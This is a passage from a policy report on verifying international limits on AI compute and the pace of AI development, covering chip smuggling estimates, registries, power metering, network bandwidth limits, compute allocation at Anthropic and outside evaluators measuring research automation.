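The two estimates are close, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the ranges are wide and both estimates rely on some of the same cases. Other researchers have reached similar totals. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are not independent either, because the ChinaTalk analyst built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its own grey-market estimate.

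According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at the company's sites. Comparing the import records with this physical count leaves a difference of 50,000 GPUs, enough for a $10^{27}$ FLOP training run in under a year. Most of them seem to be recent models, so they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

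Comparing two countries' customs records of the same trade can reveal possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method can be used now, though gaps can also come from honest mistakes and differences in how customs offices classify goods.

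The customs figures also help explain why estimates of China's share of AI compute differ. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute through legal purchases, or about 9% counting the central smuggling estimate. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The 9% figure measures ownership and the 10% figure measures location, so their closeness may be partly luck, but it suggests that the legal figure alone is too low.

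Small purchases are harder to add up. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total and were bundled into much larger contracts. A verifier can learn a lot about smuggling routes from these purchases, but very little about the total number of chips smuggled.

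### Registries and random inspections

A chip registry would give each chip a unique identity at the factory and record every later sale, move and retirement. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry. Only three include inspections of chip factories, although a registry alone can't reveal chips that were never entered in it.

A registry is near term. It needs an agreed list of chips, identities that are difficult to copy, and somebody to run it. The harder part is making sure that the entries are true, and random physical inspection is the obvious way to do that. Inspectors pick chips from the registry, go to the recorded address and check whether they are there. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of $n$ chips will include at least one of them with probability

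$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspectors need to sample 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.5% are missing, they need about 600. If one in 20,000 is missing, the level that matters for a slow training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, they need about 60,000. Random inspection could therefore expose a large shortfall with little effort, but it would be an inefficient way to find a thousand missing H100s. Finding one missing chip also doesn't show how many others are gone, so inspectors would then have to count all of that owner's chips.

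The arithmetic assumes that inspectors can visit any site at short notice and read a chip's identity there before the owner can move chips between sites. Such inspections can be done now where the owner and the state agree. Wasil and colleagues point to the American Blue Lantern programme, in which State Department staff check arms exports before and after shipment.

NVIDIA's visits suggest that the purpose of an inspection matters. In one case that Epoch AI lists as smuggling, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed, which is different from checking whether the customer was allowed to have it.

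### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors could make fewer visits if chips could prove roughly where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) examines this idea. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly could be in southern Malaysia but not in China.

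The method can prove that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. A slow reply might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply might be switched off, broken or disconnected from the internet for security. A verifier would have to follow up on both slow and missing replies. The method also can't locate a chip precisely enough to identify a building, and any machine with a copy of the chip's secret key could answer in its place. Ansari's near-term rating for this method seems fair, although chips without a suitable key would still need physical checks.

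Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had already built a version of this, software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. It was to come first to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, and customers would choose whether to install it. An honest data centre company might install it to keep track of its own equipment, but a smuggler would have no reason to.

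The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on AI chips under export control. A congressional committee has recommended passing it, along with several other measures against smuggling. Even if it becomes law, it will be of limited use for an agreement with China unless the Chinese government accepts American software on chips inside its borders, or the two sides develop a system that neither controls.

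Chips sold before any rules for new chips took effect would also have to be found by other means. If the total stock kept doubling every nine months, chips sold before the end of 2025 would make up only about 16% of it by the end of 2027. But they would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, unless their owners had retired them.

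## Power meters, chip-hour ledgers and network limits at a declared site

With a chip count, a verifier can work out the most that a site could compute. To find out what the site did compute, the verifier needs readings from inside it, such as the servers' power draw and the amount of data passing between them. These are still aggregate checks, but they require the operator's consent, so they only work at declared sites.

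The main use of such readings is compute accounting, which works a bit like a financial audit:

1. The operator keeps a ledger of what its chips did, with the operations and chip-hours that each workload used.
2. The verifier confirms that the workloads in the ledger really took place, which takes a detailed check such as re-execution.
3. The verifier uses sensors to make its own estimate of how much computing the site did in all.
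4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed workloads from this total. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

The subtraction is difficult because the ledger records the operations a model needed, while a power meter records energy.

Take a site with 100,000 H100s that runs for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It uses 216 million chip-hours and does

$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

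### Balancing the ledger

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the comparison. The simplest is to count chip-hours. An electricity meter on each server's supply shows when the server was busy, and the verifier doesn't have to convert watts into operations. Instead it converts the declared operations into chip-hours:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{best achievable utilisation}}.$$

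The formula uses the best achievable utilisation because an operator that ran its chips more efficiently than the verifier assumed would have chip-hours to spare. But many honest operators fall short of the best. If the verifier thinks 50% is achievable and the example site got 40%, the ledger accounts for only 173 million of the 216 million chip-hours. The other 43 million look like undeclared work, and at 40% utilisation they would be enough for six training runs at the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the verifier instead assumes 40% and the operator can secretly reach 50%, the same 43 million chip-hours are available for undeclared work.

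Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what others have achieved with similar workloads and clusters. They also suggest helping inefficient operators catch up, which they acknowledge would be a form of technology transfer. It is hard to imagine the United States doing this for a Chinese AI company, or China doing it for an American one.

The verifier could instead estimate the total operations from power readings and compare that with the declared operations. This is difficult because chips may repeat calculations during training, and the repeats count as hardware FLOP but not as model FLOP. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP when its chips did $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The extra $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ could come from innocent repetition or a hidden workload. A treaty could cap the number of operations that chips may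 do for each one the model needs. The strictest cap would ban repetition altogether, which would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so this method suits sites that mainly serve users.

The most detailed of the three comparisons matches physical signatures, the patterns a workload leaves in a chip's power draw and data traffic over time. The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained if its readings fit a confirmed workload. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code to learn these patterns. The inspectors would watch the operator run its usual workloads and record the readings. They would then need only the sensors until the operator introduced a new kind of workload.

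A few signatures could cover a lot of computing, because a large share of AI chips probably runs a small number of popular models. Inspectors might not have to see sensitive prompts, since a model should produce much the same sensor readings whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. Scher and Thiergart think the method could be ready in under two years. But they don't know how much a single workload's signature varies, and Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might find a way to do a workload in fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual signature.

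AI chips also do work that isn't AI, such as scientific simulation, and a verifier may have no established way to confirm the ledger entries for that work. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to ordinary processors, or letting inspectors examine it directly if it isn't secret. A crude plausibility check would also help by flagging unlikely claims, such as an AI company reporting that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

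A ledger can also have the correct total and misleading entries. An operator might enter one large training run as several small ones, and only a detailed check could show that the entries belonged to the same model.

### From watts to operations

The number of operations that a chip does is its power draw multiplied by its energy efficiency, added up over time:

$$\text{operations} = \int P(t) \times e(t)\, dt,$$

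where $P$ is power in watts and $e$ is operations per joule. An H100 that draws 700 watts at 40% utilisation does about $5.7 \times 10^{11}$ operations per joule. If every chip worked at that efficiency all the time, the verifier could read the meter and multiply.

In practice, the efficiency depends on what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues divide a chip's power use into arithmetic, data movement, and a baseline it draws whether or not it is working.

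The idle draw makes low readings ambiguous. Suppose an idle chip draws 100 watts. Then 100,000 idle chips draw 10 MW, about as much as 14,000 chips running at 700 watts with the rest switched off. A single meter for the whole site couldn't distinguish the two. The idle draw also varies with how well a chip shuts down the circuits it isn't using.

Moving data uses power without adding any operations. When a language model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens at once, so its speed is limited mainly by the chip's arithmetic. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A chip can therefore be busy all day and do little arithmetic. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

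If a verifier doesn't know whether a chip is using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, its compute estimate can be wrong by about a factor of two for that reason alone.

Clock speed and temperature have smaller effects. When a chip's clock runs faster, its power rises more steeply than its output. Chips also slow down when they get hot, so the weather can matter. Meta noticed that its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. At the example site, 1–2% of the total is $3$–$6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or up to about 60% of a run at the European threshold.

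Baker and colleagues conclude that a power reading might only give the verifier a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training in a certain way and another if it was doing a certain kind of inference. The operator would then have to produce confirmed results for one of them. This is a sensible way to use an ambiguous measurement, but it makes the power method depend even more on detailed checks.

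### Where to put the meters

A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but the reading includes cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so the verifier has to estimate the power these use and subtract it. Even a meter on each server has this problem. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kW, and the chips account for at most 5.6 kW. If the verifier's estimate of the other 4.6 kW is off by 10%, its figure for the chips is off by about 8%.

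Measuring each chip separately avoids the subtraction, but it may require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. The example site would need 100,000 sensors, compared with 12,500 server meters. An agreement covering the world's AI chips would need millions. Baker and colleagues think one sensor per server rack could be enough for a verifier that accepts larger errors.

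The verifier has to know that the meters are working and that no power bypasses them, so Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident casings, cameras and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered generators. To assure the operator that the meters aren't listening devices, both sides could agree on a simple, published design, and the operator could take apart a random sample. The meters would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors already do with some of their equipment.

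### What the experiments have measured

Most experiments with physical signals have tested whether the signals reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp's clamp sensor is the closest to what an inspector might install, but its 97% accuracy was measured on a single H200. Earlier studies that Scher and Thiergart cite also had good results, but no operator was trying to mislead the classifier.

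A large training run may be easier to recognise from the whole site's power draw than from one chip's, because thousands of chips start and stop together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, this caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could hide such signs without much difficulty. They think utilisation could be disguised too. If training normally ran at 40% utilisation and inference at 20%, a state could slow its training to 20%, and it might accept a run that took twice as long.

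Ansari found no published false-positive rate for power alone. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of about 3% came from software that used readings from inside the chip, so it is weak evidence of how a power meter would perform. The test on simulated power traces suggests that a meter might perform badly.

If the operator controls the software, it could also falsify readings that come from the chip itself. To avoid relying on these readings, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explore in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* whether a verifier can judge how heavily someone is using a GPU by giving it computations and measuring how it performs.

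Compute accounting requires knowing the number of operations across a whole site to within a few per cent, not just the type of workload. Baker and colleagues still list the modelling behind such an estimate as an open research problem, and there seems to be no public test of it on a large cluster.

### What a 5% error leaves room for

Suppose that a verifier could nevertheless estimate the total to within 5%. For the example site, that error is

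$$0.05 \times 3.1 \times 10^{26} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is more than a whole training run at the European threshold. The table shows how the problem grows with the size of the site, still at 40% utilisation for 90 days.

| H100s at the site | Total (FLOP) | 5% of the total (FLOP) | Error at which a $10^{25}$ FLOP run could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 32% |
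| 100,000 | $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | $3.1 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.32% |

A site like Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, would need measurements accurate to about 0.3%, which is well below the effect Meta saw from time of day alone. A small site can also become a problem over time, because an operator can save an unfinished model and continue training it later. At 10,000 H100s, the 5% would add up to $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 19 months.

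Installing more meters reduces only the errors that vary independently from meter to meter. If each of 12,500 server meters were wrong by 5% in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel and leave an error of about 0.04% in the total. But a mistaken assumption about operations per joule affects every server in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel. Research on converting energy to operations would therefore probably help more than research on the meters.

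High limits are easier to verify. If an agreement banned training runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP, an operator using only the 5% at the example site would need 16 years to reach the limit. This may be why assessments of the field are more optimistic than the table. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the amount of compute can be verified today or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others need major investment. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chip to be most useful early in a verification regime, before better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

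### When the ledger doesn't balance

Errors also produce false alarms. If the 5% is a standard deviation, an honest site will show an unexplained surplus of more than 5% in about one of every six quarters. A verifier watching 20 such sites would have about three false alarms every quarter. It could instead wait for a surplus of 10%, which would happen by chance at each site in about one of every 44 quarters. But it would then tolerate $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of possible hidden work at a site with 100,000 H100s.

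*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, explains why this is dangerous for a treaty. A mismatch doesn't show whether a fault or a violation caused it. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if a cheat can pass off a violation as a fault, the checks won't deter anyone. The essay proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms and their causes. For power readings, this would mean running known workloads at real sites for months, which nobody seems to have done publicly.

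Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond to a discrepancy by first asking for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission like those in nuclear arms control. If that didn't settle the matter, the verifier could take more measurements or interview more staff at the site, and later ask to see more of the operator's data. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator keep the chips off during the investigation. An operator who expects a costly investigation after every discrepancy also has a reason to keep its ledger carefully.

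### Limiting the network instead

A verifier can avoid much of this accounting if it can show that the chips cannot take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this by limiting the network. The operator would divide its chips into small groups (128 H100s each in their example), with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

The idea relies on a large difference in data traffic between training a model and answering users' questions. In one common way of training a large model, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different data. At the end of every step, each group sends out its gradients, which are proposed corrections to all of the model's weights, and receives the average across all groups. A group that answers users' questions only has to receive prompts and send back text.

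Scher and Thiergart calculate both kinds of traffic for Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion weights, and a gradient takes two bytes for each of them, or about 810 GB in total. Meta's training took roughly 6.2 seconds per step, so each group would have to send and receive

$$\frac{810\ \text{GB}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}.$$

For inference, they extrapolate from Meta's tests to 40,000 prompt tokens per second for a group of 128 chips. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.

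That comparison makes the method look more effective than it is, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Groups can do many training steps between exchanges and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts communication by a factor of 100 and that the reductions multiply. They acknowledge this is a rough guess, since much of the evidence comes from models with around a billion parameters or fewer.

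| Traffic in or out of a group of 128 H100s | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training updates | 131 GB/s |
| Training updates after a 10,000-fold reduction | 13 MB/s |
| Suggested limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 KB/s |
| Prompts coming in during inference | 85 KB/s |
| Answers going out during inference | 17 KB/s |

The suggested limit leaves room for text but would make even the most economical training about 100 times slower. Training can also be divided so that each group holds different layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart estimate that under the same limit, this would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run, even assuming generous compression.

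A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. The verifier can therefore leave such groups out of the compute accounting, whatever they are doing and however efficiently. If 90% of the example site's chips were in such groups, the verifier would only have to account for the other 10,000, and a 5% error would shrink to $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

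The method is also easy to inspect. It needs slower network equipment, cameras and visits, but no new chips or access to code. Inspectors wouldn't have to record the content of the traffic, which would be a detailed check, but they would have to make sure there were no other connections. A link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for some distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They think the system could be ready within two years, which makes it near term on the maturity scale.

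The bandwidth limit would hinder honest users. At 125 KB/s, loading the Llama model into a group's memory would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let a physical switch open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. These openings shouldn't help ordinary training much, because a 90-day run would have only 45 of them. Meta's run had about a million steps, so even a group that exchanged updates only once every 100 steps would have needed about 10,000 exchanges.

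Images, audio and video need far more data than text, so some groups might have to be text-only, with closer supervision for the rest. The limit would also need regular revision as chips improve. If a newer chip handled 2.5 times as many tokens as an H100, a group of 128 of these chips would need about 210 KB/s for its prompts, and the suggested limit would slow it down. A state that left the agreement could restore its fast network fairly quickly, although inspectors would presumably notice that they had lost access.

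### The reinforcement-learning objection

Network limits work because training needs more communication than inference, but this difference is smaller for reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning can go into generating the model's attempts at problems, which is inference. The attempts are text, so they fit through a slow connection. An operator might therefore generate attempts on the restricted groups of chips and do the learning on far fewer chips elsewhere.

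Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that network limits might not slow training much if generating training data came to take up most of the compute used in training. They published this in 2024, and the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning has grown very quickly since then, so the objection is stronger now.

One reply is that the groups need an up-to-date copy of the model to make useful attempts, and a copy is large. Sending Llama 3.1 405B at the suggested limit would take 75 days, by which time the copy would be badly out of date. But a small model of 3 GB would take less than seven hours, and training can tolerate some delay, so the reply is weak for small models, though good for the largest ones. A verifier could strengthen it by wiping the groups' memory at intervals and allowing only approved models back in, if it could quickly prove that the memory was empty.

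The operator also needs somewhere to do the learning. If every declared cluster is under the limits or fully accounted for, that has to be an undeclared cluster, which chip counts or whistleblowers might reveal. This is less reassuring if the cluster could be small. If learning took a twentieth of the compute in a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, about 1,600 H100s could do that part in 90 days, using around 2 MW, which is too little for satellites to find reliably.

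The remaining reply is for the verifier to recompute a random sample of the groups' answers and check whether they came from the declared model. This would probably be the most effective reply, but the main attraction of network limits is that they avoid such detailed checks. Without this check, the limits would still be a serious obstacle to pre-training a large model, though they would do much less to stop someone from improving a small one.

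### Checking that chips are off

The easiest thing to verify is that chips aren't running. The servers at the example site draw about 128 MW when they are all running. If the site draws almost nothing and its cooling has stopped, the verifier doesn't need to know the chips' utilisation, precision or operations per joule. Even a large measurement error would be tolerable, because 1 MW of unexplained power could run only about 780 chips, which would need a year to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The check can be used now, and an agreement to pause AI development could start with it while better methods were being prepared.

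The drawback is that the owner then can't use the chips. Scher and Thiergart see the measure as one for an emergency or a transition, because people may by then depend on AI systems for important services.

Software might be able to prove something similar without a meter. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, describes a method in which the verifier fills a chip's memory with data that would take a long time to recreate, then keeps asking questions about the data with very short deadlines. A chip that had deleted the data to make room for other work couldn't answer in time. If the questions came close enough together, a chip could do little except answer them.

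The scheme must account for the rest of the computer, because a disk or an ordinary processor might store the data or do the calculations for the chip. This requires two defences. The post describes one as feasible and the other as "fairly dicey" on an H100, and nobody had tried the scheme on that chip. A more ambitious version would let the chip run only one approved model. It depends on cryptography that hides how a program works, which would slow the computation enormously. The post warns that it probably contains major errors, so both versions belong at the speculative end of the maturity scale.

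The problem may not need a software solution. If the United States and China wanted chips that could only run one approved model, they could put them in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together.

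## How compute is divided, and how much AI research is automated

Most of the 2026 proposals would let developers keep their chips running but make their models improve more slowly. To check that, a verifier needs to know two strategic quantities besides training compute: the share of a developer's compute that goes to research instead of customers, and the share of that research that AI does.

### Why a training total isn't enough

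In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. They want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow down alone. Each would want evidence that the others had slowed down too.

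Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed with a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He would start by placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to get authoritarian states to join.

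The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has come closest to defining what a verifier would have to measure. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Applying the thresholds would require measuring how much AI research is automated, and checking that resources had moved would require knowing how a company divides its compute, usually its biggest expense.

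Training compute can't stand in for either quantity. A developer could keep every training run below a limit and still speed up its research, by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments or by having AI design better experiments. Something like the second seems to have happened at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A verifier who tracked only training totals would have missed the change.

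In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). To check compliance with such a rule, a verifier would have to know which model a company's researchers are using, which neither a compute share nor an automation share would reveal. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims that verification tools could one day prove. Amodo has an interest in the idea because it is building such tools, which are still at the pilot stage.

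### What a company's accounts reveal

The best public figures on how a developer divides its compute come from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the following split from it.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
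| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of the total | 52% | 66% |

Only the first two rows come from the filing. Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of free access and got the research figure by subtraction. If a rule capped research at 70% of compute, Anthropic would comply with a share of 66%, but it would exceed the cap at 73% if free access counted as research.

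The research figure also combines experiments with final training runs, which produce a finished model. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP takes about 690 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.4 billion, or a little under a quarter of the $5.93 billion. Anthropic's accounts would look the same if it had spent the money on four such runs and hardly any experiments, or only on experiments. Epoch AI's estimates of the split between experiments and final runs also rely on public evidence.

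Shares of spending can also differ from shares of computing. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, which don't all cost the same per operation. If research ran on chips that cost half as much per operation as the ones serving customers, 66% of the spending would buy about 80% of the operations.

The total is fairly solid evidence, because investors can sue over false accounts and the suppliers' invoices should match it. The division between research and customers depends much more on the company's word. Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and, as Tom's Hardware notes, doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Accounts also come out months after the period they cover, and the split can change quickly. Paying customers' share of the bill fell from 44% to 27% in a year. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan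 Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so it has no comparable public prospectus.

### Cluster allocation records

A cluster's scheduling software logs which job got which chips, and for how long. These allocation records would fix some of the problems with accounts, because they are up to date and measured in chip-hours, which don't depend on prices. A final training run would also be fairly easy to pick out, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so its cloud providers could confirm the log's total chip-hours.

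Verifiers couldn't confirm what the computing jobs were for. Sensors that distinguish training from inference would be of limited help, because a lot of AI research now consists of inference. For example, Claude uses chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a paying customer or for an Anthropic researcher.

A verifier could use customers' bills to partly check how a company divides its compute. Many customers pay by the token, so the verifier could estimate how much computing their tokens needed and compare the result with the chip-hours logged as customer service. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to process $10^{15}$ tokens. This would take about 280 million H100-hours at 20% utilisation, or 560 million at 10%. Even with this much uncertainty, the check would expose a company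 that had labelled most of its research as customer service. The verifier would also need the number of active parameters, which Anthropic is unlikely to reveal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture is one of the few subjects Anthropic withholds even from the evaluators who work in its offices.

### How much of the research AI does

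In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's index grades its research work by how much of it Claude does, and the 26% is work graded AL4, in which Claude leads and people supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to do the grading.

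OpenAI's claims are harder to quantify. Its post *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work. It based the announcement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two companies' claims can't be compared, because OpenAI's describe what a system can do and Anthropic's index describes how much of the work a system does.

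The share of AI research that is automated depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose that AI leads 60 tasks that would each take a person an hour, while people lead 40 tasks that take ten hours each. AI then leads 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the hours. A rule that set a threshold for automation would have to specify the unit, because a company free to choose could report either figure.

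Using Claude as the grader is a weakness, but the February figure limits the possible error. If the grader had wrongly given 5% of ordinary work the top grade, the index couldn't have been under 1% that month. This limit applies to August only if the same model graded both months in the same way. If a newer model graded the August work, some of the rise could come from the change of grader.

The 26% also can't explain the doubling in speed that METR found. Suppose the index counts work by the time people would need for it, and that Claude did its 26% instantly while helping with nothing else. People would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go

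$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from AI that assists people without leading, or from causes other than AI. METR's interviews fit the first explanation, since staff said that research mainly advances with AI as an assistant. An agreement that limited only the work that AI leads might therefore miss most of its effect.

Other popular measures have the opposite problem. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but human code review has become the bottleneck. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee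 doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Independent tests of what models can do don't rely on the company's own ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites one test in which models get a published paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later. METR measures how long a task models can complete, and found that one Anthropic model could manage at least 16 hours of work. These tests can show that a claim of automation is plausible, but they can't confirm that a company really uses its models that way. Anthropic itself says that measuring the effect on AI development requires evidence from inside the companies.

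Outsiders also usually test released models, while the researchers use newer ones. An Anthropic document based on released models had estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times when it included models Anthropic had not released.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's assessment is the most thorough outside check of research automation so far. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and looked at internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

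Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that growth sped up by a factor of about 2, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmarks may overstate progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

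If a rule took effect when progress doubled in speed, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Such a rule is a real possibility because companies already report against that number. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. An outside evaluator can clearly add something here, even if only by reporting that a company has rounded in its own favour.

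The public can't check METR's work, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is good if the aim is to slow AI down, but the redactions mean that outsiders now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

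McCandlish also said that the assessment was separate from Amodei's embedded evaluators, who have a permanent place inside the company. Anthropic announced the first of them in October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

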